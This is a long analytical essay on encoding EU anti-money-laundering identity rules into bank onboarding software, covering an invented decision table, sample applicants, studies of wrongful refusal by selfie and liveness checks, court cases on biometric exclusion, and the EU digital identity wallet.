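The table below is an invented example for an EU bank that opens accounts remotely. It assumes that both the AMLR and the CDD standards apply. Rows marked "draft" are based on the February draft of the standards, so the bank would have to check them against the text the Commission adopts. The engine works down the table and applies each row that fits, stopping if a row sends the file to an employee.

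| Condition | Legal source | Action | Reason code | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant opens the form | Article 13 GDPR; Article 76(2) AMLR | Show the notice; offer a video call or branch visit beside the selfie check | NOTICE_SHOWN | Version of the notice, route chosen |
| They have an electronic identity at level "substantial" or "high" | Article 22(6) AMLR; draft Article 7(1) | Verify with it; skip the document and face rows | EID_USED | Scheme, level, data received |
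| They have none, or the bank cannot reasonably expect one | Draft Article 7(2) and (4) | Open the document route | EID_NONE or EID_UNREASONABLE | The applicant's answer, schemes available that day |
| A picture is unreadable or the connection drops | Draft Article 7(3)(c) and (d) | Ask for a new picture; after three attempts, send to an employee | IMAGE_QUALITY | Each picture, number of attempts |
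| The document has expired | Draft Article 7(3)(e) | Ask for another; if there is none, send to an employee | DOC_EXPIRED | Expiry date, capture date |
| The document shows signs of forgery | Draft Article 6(3) | Send to an employee | DOC_ALTERED | Failed test, pictures |
| It lacks a signature, number, expiry date or security features, but has a state issuer, names, date of birth and photo | Draft Article 6(2) | Ask for the reason; send to an employee | DOC_RELAXED | What is missing, the reason given |
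| The liveness test fails | Draft Article 7(3)(a) | Video call with an employee | LIVENESS_FAILED | Video, test result |
| The face score is below 0.80 | Draft Article 7(3)(a) and (d) | One new selfie, then a video call with an employee | FACE_BELOW | Scores, threshold, software version |
| An item of identity data is missing | Article 22(1) AMLR; draft Article 6(2) | Ask the applicant or query a register | DATA_MISSING | Source of each item |
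| A sanctions list or a list of politically exposed persons shows a possible match | Article 20 AMLR | Send to an employee | LIST_HIT | List version, employee's finding |
| Every check has succeeded or an employee has resolved it | Articles 18 and 76(5)(b) AMLR | An employee reviews the file and approves it | ACCEPTED | Employee, note, time |
| An employee has tried every route the bank offers and cannot verify the person | Articles 21 and 76(5)(b) AMLR | The employee refuses and sends an explanation; a separate system handles any suspicion report | NOT_VERIFIED | Routes tried, reasons, message |
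| A refused person objects | Article 76(5)(c) AMLR | A second employee reviews the case within a month | CHALLENGED | Objection, result, reply |
| Five years have passed since the refusal or the end of the relationship | Article 77 AMLR | Delete the file | DELETED | Date of deletion |
| No other row fits | Article 20(4) AMLR | Send to an employee | NO_RULE | The whole file |

Of these numbers, only the five years come directly from the AMLR. The bank took the one-month period for an objection from the GDPR and chose the 0.80, the three attempts and the single extra selfie itself. A supervisor who asks about those choices will want better reasons than that they were the provider's defaults.

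Every table needs a NO_RULE row to set the outcome for cases its author did not foresee. If the bank leaves the row out, the engine uses its manufacturer's default, which may well be a refusal.

### Three applicants

Marek has an electronic identity card from a notified scheme, which is one that his country has reported to the European Commission so that other member states will recognise it. He logs in with the card at level "high", and the software records EID_USED. The card supplies his names, date and place of birth and one nationality. It does not supply his second nationality or his address, so DATA_MISSING applies and the app asks him for both. A population register confirms the address. The draft's preamble accepts that a bank need verify only one nationality if the person declares the others in good faith, so a rule demanding proof of each would have delayed Marek unnecessarily.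 An employee checks that the stated purpose of the account makes sense and approves it. No software scanned Marek's face, so the bank needed no legal ground for processing biometric data.

Amira, whose face match narrowly failed in the earlier example, has a valid passport and no electronic identity. The software records EID_NONE, accepts the passport and scores her selfie at 0.79. Under FACE_BELOW, she gets a second try. She takes it in the same dim kitchen and scores 0.78, so the app offers her a video call. The employee sees both scores, both selfies and a note that the pictures were dark. Since people often misjudge strangers' faces, the bank does not let him overrule the software by eye alone. He asks Amira to turn on a light and repeats the comparison, which now gives 0.86. He also has her show a driving licence with a newer photograph, then records his reasons and approves the account.

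If a strict supervisor objects that the call merely continued a doubtful process, the bank can answer that the selfie check stopped and the call provided new evidence.

Selam is a refugee. Her residence document comes from the immigration office and shows her names, date of birth, photo, number and expiry date, but no signature, so she falls under DOC_RELAXED. The app asks why she has no other document, and she chooses "refugee status". The provider has no template for this document and its software can do little to check authenticity, so an employee looks up the document number with the issuing office. The face match succeeds. Her place of birth is still missing, but the draft requires only the country unless the document gives more, and an official letter about her asylum claim shows the country. If she had offered a birth certificate in Tigrinya, the bank would have had to make sure it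 understood the text. The bank records her refugee status in place of a nationality, and an employee approves the account two days after she applied.

Suppose the bank changes one cell so that the system refuses an applicant whose second selfie scores below 0.80 and tells her she may request a review. Amira's path is the same up to the second selfie, but the system then refuses her without any employee having seen her file. If she reads to the end of the message and replies, an employee calls her, perhaps a week later, and she gets her account. Otherwise, she remains refused, and the bank keeps her file for five years.

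In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, the software refused 2,940 genuine people. If one in ten asked for a review and the reviewers made no mistakes, 294 would get their accounts and 2,646 would not. The changed table probably does not meet Article 76(5)(b) AMLR, but both versions would pass a technical test because the software does exactly what the cell specifies.

### Words that resist a number

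Under the draft, a remote check must stop if there are "any doubts" about identity. The table replaces this with a score below 0.80, which leaves out every doubt that the software does not measure. For example, an applicant may score 0.91 while someone off camera tells her what to type. An employee would notice this, but the table has no row for it. The threshold may also vary between applicants. The conceptual model by Vaidya and Awasthi includes comparison logic that adjusts to image quality, so two applicants with the same score could get different results, and the bank's log would be wrong if it recorded "0.80" each time.

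In the draft, "doubts" has opposite effects for company owners and for remote checks. Doubts about a company's real owner would let the firm fall back on naming senior managers, so AMLA had reason to read the word narrowly, and Recital 10 explains that difficulty in identifying the owner does not amount to "doubts". In a remote check, doubts stop the firm from going ahead. I therefore think a bank would be drawing a weak analogy if it cited Recital 10 to argue that a dark selfie is only a difficulty.

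Decision rules usually turn "legitimate reason" into a drop-down menu. Engineers typically create one entry for each of the three statuses named in the draft article and omit the "such as" that precedes them, although the preamble extends to anyone "otherwise vulnerable". A woman who left her papers behind when she fled a violent husband has a good reason, but the menu has no entry for it. A fourth entry, "another reason", with a text box that goes to an employee, would allow for such cases. It takes a few minutes of staff time per case, which is perhaps why menus so often lack it.

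The fallback applies when electronic identification is "not available" or "cannot reasonably be expected". PXL Vision, a company that sells identity checks, gives the example of customers from outside the EU whose documents have no readable chip or electronic identity function. The example is sensible, but the rule becomes too narrow if an engineer implements it as a lookup by nationality. An Italian who never activated her electronic identity, or who is waiting two weeks for a new PIN, would then count as having one. Recording EID_NONE for everyone who skips the electronic identity screen is also a problem, because the draft requires the bank to be able to justify the fallback, and its log would contain thousands of justifications that no applicant gave.

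EBF (2026) asked AMLA to consider how far each member state has adopted the new electronic identities. An engineer would then store availability as data, in a maintained list of schemes by country and date, rather than write it into the program. If AMLA has instead left the choice of method to firms, as the banks also requested, the bank can delete a condition from one row.

"Meaningful" human intervention is the hardest of these terms to write into a rule because it describes how a person thinks. Didit points out that no fixed number of minutes or form fields separates a real review from a nominal one. Software can only measure traces of a review, such as whether the file stayed open for a minute or the comment has at least twenty characters. Reviewers learn what the system measures, so they leave the file open and type "checked, all in order". These measurements work better for flagging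 reviews that may be nominal. A bank could look more closely at an employee who agrees with the software in 999 of 1,000 cases, but it should not treat a long comment as proof that the reviewer considered the case.

In all four cases, the engineer has to choose a substitute for the legal wording, and that substitute excludes people the wording would have covered. The bank can at least make these exclusions visible by recording, beside each parameter, the legal words, the substitute, who falls outside it, who approved it and when someone will review it. It can then sample the people who were excluded and ask a lawyer what the original words would have meant for them.

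### How the encoding goes wrong

Some faults come from the way rules interact, so nobody notices them by reading one row at a time.

Retry limits are a classic way for a refusal to go unrecorded. One rule allows three pictures and another ends the session after 20 minutes, but no rule covers the time between the third failed picture and the end of the session. After the third dark picture, the app greys out the camera button until the session expires, and the database records the application as abandoned instead of refused. The bank can catch this by testing an application in which every picture fails and checking its final status. The rules in the table above send the third failure to an employee for this reason.

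Another fault is using one reason code for different problems. Suppose a month's log has 700 entries marked FACE_FAILED, of which 600 are dark selfies and 100 are masks or replayed videos. The bank cannot advise honest applicants to find better light without also advising the impostors. If the total rises to 900, it cannot tell whether the cause is more selfies taken on dark winter evenings or an organised attack. If it has a rule that blocklists anyone marked FACE_FAILED, the rule will block 600 people for bad lighting. Didit's separate results for liveness and face match would prevent this, provided the bank's own system doesn't merge them when it imports the data.

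Banks also set thresholds by cost alone. With the figures from the earlier example, suppose admitting an impostor costs the bank €2,000 and losing a genuine customer costs it €30.

| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors admitted | 100 × €2,000 = €200,000 | 20 × €2,000 = €40,000 |
| Genuine people refused | 2,940 × €30 = €88,200 | 7,840 × €30 = €235,200 |
| Total | €288,200 | €275,200 |

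The tighter threshold saves the bank €13,000 but refuses 4,900 more genuine people. If a lost customer cost €35 instead of €30, the looser threshold would be cheaper by €11,500, so a €5 change in a guessed figure decides whether those people are refused. The calculation also leaves out the applicants' own losses, because the bank does not bear them. A bank could account for harm to applicants by setting a separate limit, such as a maximum false rejection rate, and minimising its costs only within that limit.

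Didit charges $0.33 for a full identity check, while a three-minute human review costs about €2. This difference adds to the pressure to refer fewer cases, because a product manager who wants to save money will look at referrals first.

The last of these faults can develop without any change to the system. Didit's guide, last updated on 26 November 2026, still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, although the EU had by then postponed them to December 2027. A rule engine using the same outdated date would start applying these duties sixteen months early.

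The new anti-money-laundering rules have several start dates, so a program can't switch to all of them on one day. The CDD standards will probably apply later than the AMLR, and AMLA gives 10 July 2029 as their start date for football agents and professional clubs. Under the February draft, the one-year and five-year periods for updating existing customers' files start only when the standards apply. If that happened on 1 March 2028, the file of a low-risk customer who joined in 2015 would have to be updated by 1 March 2033. A program that counts five years from the last update would mark thousands of such files overdue on the first day and might restrict the accounts.

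A bank can limit the damage from mistakes in its rules by running each changed rule on last month's applications before it goes live and reading the files whose outcome changes. Reading all 100,000 files would take too long, but staff can usually find a mistake within an hour by reading the 60 that change from "accept" to "refuse".

### Law as code, and language models that apply policy

Researchers have tried for decades to write law directly in a formal language. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed one such language, Catala. Lawyers and programmers write the code together, next to the text of the statute, and the language has a built-in structure for a general rule with exceptions, which is how statutes tend to be written. The researchers used Catala to encode the French system of family benefits and found a bug in the government's implementation.

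This is good evidence that careful encoding exposes errors, but benefit formulas are unusually easy to encode because the legislator has already written them almost as calculations. The identity rules mix a few calculations with words such as "reasonable". Catala could express the five-year retention period and the order of the verification routes, but the programmer would still have to decide who has a "legitimate reason".

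*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) compared the code that legally trained participants wrote for the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. Checking the code for technical consistency made the versions considerably more alike, but the participants still ran into ambiguities that only legal interpretation could settle. This suggests that a bank could have two people encode a difficult duty independently and refer each difference to a lawyer. Agreement between the two versions is only weak evidence that they are correct, since both coders may have adopted the same convenient reading.

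Language models offer a quicker route. The model can read the policy and the file and give a verdict, or it can only translate the policy into formal rules that an ordinary program applies. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested the second design on US tax questions in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, and priced the mistakes using the penalties that real taxpayers face. Performance improved dramatically when they translated the rules into logic in advance and gave the model well-chosen examples of how to describe a case formally. Pricing errors would be useful for identity checks too, though wrongful refusals have no published amount like a tax penalty's.

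In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless and colleagues (2025) divide the work in a similar way for company policies. A language model translates the policy into formal logic, with optional human guidance, and software later checks statements against it, comparing several independent translations of each statement when accuracy matters most. They report more than 99% soundness, meaning that when the system confirms a statement, it is almost always right. That figure does not measure how many correct statements the system fails to confirm. In a sign-up process, an employee would have to review each unconfirmed statement.

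A deeper objection is that the software checks statements against the formal version of the policy. If the translation has turned "such as refugee status" into "refugee status", the system will reliably confirm that the woman without papers does not qualify. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2025 and will make fewer plain misreadings, but even a better model has to narrow the phrase somewhere if it must produce a yes or no.

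Commercial products have moved ahead of this research. Didit lets clients connect an AI agent, describe the checks they want in ordinary words and have the agent create and publish the workflow. Its compliance assistant lists the rules that apply to a business and builds the checks, and a sample screen shows the workflow as meeting every obligation. The guide gives no error rate for either feature. No tool could yet confirm full compliance with the CDD standards, because the Commission has not adopted them. A bank that uses such an agent should let it draft workflows but not publish them, because the AMLR requires firms to approve their own controls.

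Before trusting a model with verdicts, a bank would need to test it on files whose correct outcome lawyers have agreed. If the model makes no mistakes in 300 files, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 1% (three divided by the number of tests), which still allows up to 1,000 errors among 100,000 applicants. Unusual cases are a bigger worry. If one applicant in 200 has a document like Selam's, a random sample of 300 will contain only one or two of them, too few to show how the model treats refugees, so the bank has to collect such files deliberately.

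Using a language model to decide also makes decisions harder to explain. The model's written reasons may not match what produced the verdict, and the same file can get a different answer on another day or after an update. The bank would have to store the model's version and exact instructions with each file. A rule engine gives the same result every time, and the matching row in the decision table is the reason for it. For now, language models are safer in supporting jobs, such as comparing a newly adopted legal text with the existing rows, inventing difficult test applicants, or flagging text-box answers that an employee should review promptly.

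## Who is wrongly refused, and what protects them?

In the invented example of 100,000 applicants, the software refused 3% of genuine people at the looser threshold and 8% at the tighter one. In a US government study, all five commercial products refused more than 8%, and the worst refused over half.

### The 2024 equity study

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the US government's Login.gov service, recruited volunteers between August 2023 and April 2024 to find out whether remote identity checks refuse some groups more often than others. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, analysed the results of the 3,991 who finished. Each of them used their own phone to photograph an identity card and take a selfie for every product tested. The researchers gave the products animal names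 to hide who made them.

| Product | Genuine people refused | Margin | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black people and people with the darkest skin tones, refused more often |
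| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None reported |

Fatima and colleagues called a product inequitable if any group's refusal rate fell outside the margin around the product's average. "Equitable" therefore means only that the differences could be due to chance, and a product is more likely to be called equitable when the samples are small. Badger could have refused one group three times as often as another and still been called equitable. Only 576 participants had the darkest skin tones, and Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all refused them at rates close to the upper limit of the margin.

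The volunteers did not learn whether they had passed, so nobody retook a bad selfie as a real applicant might. That probably makes the refusal rates too high. But the figures also leave out people who gave up midway, who may be the least comfortable with the technology, and this could make the rates too low. The researchers point out that the alternative to a check with a 10% error rate may be a trip to an office, or a check of name, birth date and social security number that a thief can pass more easily.

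The study counted every refusal the same way, whichever step caused it. GSA promised in *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* that a full report in 2025 would show which step caused the most refusals and whether owners of newer phones did better.

### Document, liveness or face?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the steps one at a time, in a demonstration in 2023 and 2024 and then in a "rally" in 2025.

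Software is best at comparing the faces. In the demonstration, 1,633 volunteers supplied selfies and identity cards, and the median product failed to match about 0.2% of genuine pairs, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* attributes 55% of the errors to an earlier stage, when the software had to find and read the small portrait on the card. Some poor products are still on offer, though. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that, of the 16 products in the 2025 rally, five met all the goals DHS had set for matching, but three failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs.

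Liveness checks vary more. Passive ones judge an ordinary picture, while active ones ask the applicant to blink or move their head. In the demonstration, the median active product passed 85% of genuine people. Active products wrongly refused 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. The median passive product made no errors, but the worst passed only 62% of genuine people. Paravision, which sells passive software and so has an interest in the comparison, says that in 2025 DHS again found higher error rates among older people with some active products.

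The document test is the weakest step. DHS did not publish detailed results from the demonstration, but Arun Vemury, the director of its biometric centre, told Nextgov/FCW that the error rates were "quite large" (*DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy*, 2025). In the rally, four of seven products refused more genuine cards than DHS's threshold allowed, and one refused over 97% of them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The cards came only from Maryland and California, so the results are weak evidence of how the same software would treat a rarely seen foreign document.

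An applicant has to pass all three steps. SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of products, and the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users. Fewer than 1% of the combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. These figures need some care. Since 3,024 equals 12 × 12 × 21, DHS presumably paired every document test with every face matcher and every liveness check, including the bad ones, which no sensible buyer would do. GSA had volunteers use complete products, and the median product accepted about 85% of them. SAIC also has a commercial interest, because it runs the test laboratory and sells testing. Even so, Vemury said that only 5% of the combinations accepted at least 90% of genuine users.

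### A dark room and the wrong phone

Most laboratory tests use good light and a member of staff who helps with the picture. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested how well liveness checks work without that light and help. They ran nine commercial passive products on pictures of 634 paid volunteers, taken with three phones. The vendors had set their products to refuse about 1% of genuine people.

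In office light, with staff helping, seven of the nine products kept refusals below 3% on every phone. Four did so when an app took the picture automatically, and only one did in near darkness. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that the typical product's refusal rate is 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in the dark. Some results were far from typical. One product refused almost nobody in office light, but in the dark it refused 66% of the pictures from an iPhone 14 and 4% of those from a Samsung Galaxy S22.

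Refusal rates differed almost as much between phones as between vendors. All three phones were fairly recent models, so the experiment cannot show how often people with cheap or old phones would be refused. These people are more likely to be poor, and a demographic table would reveal the problem only if it included income or the make of phone.

### People whom accuracy cannot help

A false rejection rate counts people who reached a verdict. It misses anyone who could not start or finish.

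Someone without a standard document may have nothing the software recognises, even where the law relaxes its requirements, as AMLA's draft does for refugees. Some US agencies have instead asked multiple-choice questions about a person's past. CBPP's *Remote Identity Proofing* says these questions usually come from the person's credit history. There is little to ask a young adult who has never borrowed. Someone without a suitable phone may borrow a relative's, but several applications from one device can look like organised fraud.

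Active liveness checks are the clearest example of exclusion. A person with facial paralysis may be unable to blink, and a blind person cannot see whether their face is inside the frame. Correctly detecting that someone did not blink does not count as a software error, so a vendor could reduce its error rate to zero and still exclude these people.

Vemury warned that firms tend to assume a refused person was a fraudster, and that from the outside it is hard to tell a fraud attack from someone who gave up.

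### Pa Edrissa Manjang's selfies

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. To get work through the app he had to pass selfie checks, which Uber runs to meet its UK licensing requirements, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*. He had continual trouble with the checks, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. Uber removed him from the platform in 2021. His solicitors, Bates Wells, say Uber told him of "continued mismatches" in his photos.

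Manjang went to an employment tribunal in October 2021, claiming indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation (Moss (2024), *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*). Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that puts one group at a particular disadvantage and that the employer cannot justify. A selfie check that recognises Black faces less reliably would be an example. His union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, said the number of selfies Uber had asked him for amounted to racial harassment, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

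Uber tried to have the claim struck out. The judge refused after a hearing in 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. The parties settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024, before the final hearing listed for November. Uber had already let Manjang back onto the platform. Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case* reports that Uber maintained its check includes "robust human review".

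BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) notes that, because the case settled, no tribunal decided whether the software was biased. The judge's refusal shows only that the claim was arguable. The case is better evidence of how much money and time such a claim takes. Manjang's union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, funded him, and after almost two and a half years his case was still at a preliminary stage. Someone refused once by an online bank will seldom have that kind of help or as much reason to persist.

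### Pragya Prasun and the blink

In July 2023, Pragya Prasun, who had survived an acid attack that damaged her eyes, went to a branch of India's ICICI Bank to open an account. The bank's digital know-your-customer (KYC) procedure included a liveness check, and staff insisted that she blink, according to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*. The staff could see that the woman in front of them was a live person, but they could not complete the procedure unless she blinked.

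She and other survivors petitioned the Supreme Court of India, which heard their case with that of Amar Jain, who is blind. According to Court Book's *Supreme Court Directs Inclusive eKYC Norms, Recognises Digital Access as Fundamental Right*, the petitioners objected to live photographs, signatures drawn with a mouse or finger, complicated uploads and one-time codes that expire too soon. They mainly challenged the KYC rules of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank.

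On 30 April 2025 the Court ruled for them. The two judges held that bridging the digital divide was a constitutional imperative, needed for a life of dignity and equal participation, and no longer a matter of policy discretion, according to The Week's *'Digital access intrinsic component' SC directs inclusive KYC process for disabled* (2025). They gave the government and the RBI twenty directions. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible* and Juris Hour's *Supreme Court Directs Inclusive Digital KYC For Acid Attack Survivors* reproduce several of them:

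- People in the petitioners' position must have an accessible alternative way to complete KYC.
- Regulated firms must display notices about the alternative methods.
- Digital services need sign-language interpretation, captions and audio descriptions, and public information must come in formats such as Braille and easy-to-read text.
- Staff of regulated firms must receive disability training.
- The RBI must monitor whether firms comply.

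Within two weeks, the Department of Telecommunications sent mobile operators a circular, *Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025* (2025). The circular passes on an instruction, but it does not show that a blind customer can now get a SIM card. For banks, where Prasun's trouble began, much depends on the RBI's monitoring. A rule that allows alternatives achieves little if the clerk at the counter has never heard of them, so the directions on notices and training may matter as much as the one on alternatives.

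Prasun's claim was far easier to prove than Manjang's. A person who cannot blink will obviously fail a blink test, so the Court needed no statistics. Manjang would probably have had to show that the software failed Black couriers more often than others, but Uber and its supplier held the data.

### Which protections bite in the EU

A refused applicant in the EU meets the same divide.

**Discrimination law** protects people in access to goods and services on grounds of race, under Directive 2000/43/EC, and sex, under Directive 2004/113/EC. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the firm has to disprove it. No equivalent directive covers disability or age outside employment, but banks face a wider rule for payment accounts. Article 15 of Directive 2014/92/EU forbids them to discriminate against applicants legally resident in the EU on any ground in Article 21 of the EU's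 Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes disability and age. Article 76(2) AMLR also bans decisions that lead to discriminatory outcomes. These protections are strong in law, but someone who knows only that her own selfie failed has no facts about anyone else's, and may never be able to shift the burden of proof.

**The GDPR's accuracy duty** in Article 5(1)(d) does more to help an applicant correct the record than to overturn the refusal. If the bank stored "score 0.79" for Amira, the applicant whose dark selfie narrowly failed, the entry is accurate because that was her score. But if it stored "not the holder of this passport", the entry is false and she can have it corrected under Article 16. The correction matters if the provider shares the label with other clients, but it does not by itself open the account.

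The fairness duty in Article 5(1)(a) goes further. Under Recital 71, firms should minimise the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects, though the recital sets no numerical limit. Article 5(2) requires the firm to be able to show that it complies. A data-protection authority can therefore ask a bank for its evidence, and a bank that has never tested how its software treats older people would struggle to show that it treats them fairly.

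**Accessibility law** would help most in a case like Prasun's. The European Accessibility Act, Directive (EU) 2019/882, has applied since 28 June 2025. It requires consumer banking services to provide identification methods that are "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust", and sets a similar requirement for online shops and marketplaces. One person who cannot operate a blink test is enough to show a breach. A firm can plead a disproportionate burden, and the smallest service firms are exempt, but a bank that already employs staff who make video calls could hardly argue that offering an alternative is disproportionate. The Act does not protect someone whose only disadvantage is dark skin or an old phone.

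**The right to a basic payment account** extends to people without a fixed address and to asylum seekers. The bank must open the account or refuse within ten business days of receiving a complete application, and must normally give reasons for a refusal in writing. The word "complete" weakens this protection, because a bank can argue that an application without a successful identity check is incomplete. It can also rely on the exception for accounts that would breach anti-money-laundering law. Both arguments fail if the bank had another way to identify the applicant and never offered it. The right therefore works best when someone can point to an option, such as a branch visit or video call, that the refusal message left out.

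### Does anyone have to count?

Neither the GDPR nor the AMLR requires a bank to publish how many genuine people it refuses. The AI Act's accuracy rules for high-risk systems do not cover checks that only confirm a claimed identity, and ETSI lets providers miss their own targets.

Voluntary certification comes closer to protecting people from wrongful refusal. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login, includes a false reject rate for genuine documents in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2024). The contents list of its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) marks the evaluation of differences between demographic groups as "Optional". In the United States, assessors have been able since March 2026 to check providers against criteria based on NIST's identity-proofing rules, which limit false rejections, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity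 certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

Published tests often hide the names that a buyer or claimant needs. GSA gives the products it tests animal code names, and DHS gives them numbers. Successful vendors tend to identify themselves afterwards. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that four of the five that met all the face-matching goals did so. But a bank cannot look up whether its provider is Hedgehog, and a Black applicant whom Dingo refused cannot use GSA's findings in court unless she can find out that the product was Dingo. NIST publishes error rates by age, sex and race in *FRTE Demographics*, but only for face-matching algorithms, and face matching is the step at which software does best. Two of GSA's five products used algorithms that NIST had not tested.

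New Zealand's government was more open about its own service and published its test results. According to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report*, the software passed every genuine live selfie from 148 volunteers. The department found no statistically significant disadvantage for Māori or Pasifika people, but the chance of a false acceptance varied for these groups, partly because of image quality. Zero errors in 148 attempts is compatible with a true rate of wrongful refusal of up to about 2%, and the limit is higher for each ethnic group because each is smaller.

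Even providers may not know how often their software blocks genuine people. Vemury said they often depend on clients to tell them, and those clients tend to assume every refusal is a fraud. Rates by group are even harder to measure, because a bank can read age, sex and nationality off the passport but has no record of race, and would need an exception under Article 9 GDPR to create one. Testing paid volunteers, as GSA's study did, is a better way to measure rates by group.

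### Do fewer refusals mean more fraud?

When asked to refuse fewer people and make refusals more equal, vendors point to a trade-off between convenience and security. Microblink, which sells document checks, says some products block fraud aggressively but create unacceptable friction, while others approve more people but let more fraud in. Fraud is a real threat to these checks. GSA disclosed that numerous potentially fraudulent accounts had passed Login.gov's identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *Hacks cause Login.gov to advance digital ID verification through remote proofing*.

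The argument is correct for a single product, but the 2025 rally allows a comparison between products. The liveness figures come from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*:

| Product | Step | Genuine refused | Fakes or attacks admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed (no. 4) | Document | over 97% | over 10% |
| Unnamed (no. 5) | Document | 0.6% | 13.8% |
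| Microblink, by its own account | Document | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| Idemia | Liveness, active | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Identy.io | Liveness, active | about 6% | 0% |
| Paravision | Liveness, passive | under 0.5% | 1.7% |

A bank that used product no. 4 would refuse nearly all its honest customers and still admit more than one forgery in ten. Switching to Microblink's product would reduce both errors, so the bank could not justify its refusals as necessary to prevent fraud. Choosing among the good products does involve a trade-off between the two errors. Paravision's refused fewer genuine people than Identy.io's but let some attacks through, so a bank that fears masks more than lost customers could reasonably prefer Identy.io's.

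The industry's objection is strongest on equal treatment of groups, which is harder to achieve than a low overall refusal rate. If a product refuses 20% of one racial group and 10% of everybody else, the bank could lower the threshold for that group alone. But it would then be sorting applicants by race and making the group's members easier to impersonate. In the rally, the median face matcher accepted impostors who resembled their victim in age, sex and race about 11 times as often as random impostors, and a competent thief will look for a victim who resembles them.

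The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* makes a different defence, that the gaps between groups are small in absolute terms. It relies on older NIST figures for false matches, nearly all below 1%. A false match means an impostor is accepted, so these figures do not address complaints about refusal rates of 10% or more.

Many refusals also have nothing to do with how strict the face match is, and happen because the software could not read the portrait, the room was dark, or the applicant could not blink. Howard and colleagues warn that a firm whose software fails easily may be tempted to loosen its settings for everyone, and would then catch fewer attacks even in good light. The firm can avoid this by using a better product or prompting applicants to turn on a lamp. For people who cannot make the gesture, a video call admits no extra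 impostors as long as the employee asks for evidence as strong as the software would have, though the bank has to pay for the employee's time.

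## What changes when people prove identity with a digital wallet?

Better software and brighter rooms reduce wrongful refusals, but a selfie check still has to judge a face and a document from pictures. The EU Digital Identity Wallet takes most of that work away from the bank. It is a phone app that holds official data about its owner and shares it with her consent. The 2024 amendment to the eIDAS Regulation requires every member state to offer one. A state can build the app itself, commission a company to build it, or recognise a product developed independently, as Manaila and Tullis explain on the Identity Week website.

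### From a photograph to a signature

The wallet stores credentials. According to the EDPS's *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025), a credential contains attributes, such as a name or birth date, in a form that software can verify. The issuer, which vouches for the attributes, signs them with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can detect even a one-letter change but cannot use that key to produce a valid signature. The issuer does not have to take part when the owner shows the credential, so it is harder for the issuer to track which firms the owner deals with.

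A plastic identity card shows everything printed on it, even to a wine shop that only needs to know the buyer's age. Selective disclosure lets a wallet's owner prove one attribute without revealing the rest. The issuer's software combines each attribute with a random number and converts the result into a hash, a short code that nobody can turn back into the original. The issuer then signs the list of hashes. To prove that the buyer is over 18, her wallet sends the shop the signed list, that one attribute and its random number. The shop's software computes the hash again and looks for it in the list. Without the random numbers, the shop could hash all of the roughly 40,000 possible birth dates in 110 years and see which one matched.

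If the wallet sends the same signed list twice, two shops that compare their records can tell they served the same person. A wallet can avoid this by using each copy of a credential only once. The EDPS also discusses anonymous credentials, which let people prove a fact without identifying themselves, but notes that few systems use them yet. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital-rights groups warn the safeguards aren't ready and the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. The risk of tracking matters less when someone opens a bank account, because the bank has to know her name anyway.

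When an applicant shows a bank her credential, the check runs roughly as follows:

1. The app shows her who is asking and for which data, and she approves the request with a PIN or a biometric.
2. The bank's software finds the issuer's public key on an official list and verifies the signature.
3. It recomputes the hash of each attribute it has received.
4. It checks that the credential has not expired and that the issuer has not revoked it.
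5. It sends the phone a fresh random number to sign. Only the device for which the issuer created the credential can do this, so a stolen copy of the data is useless.

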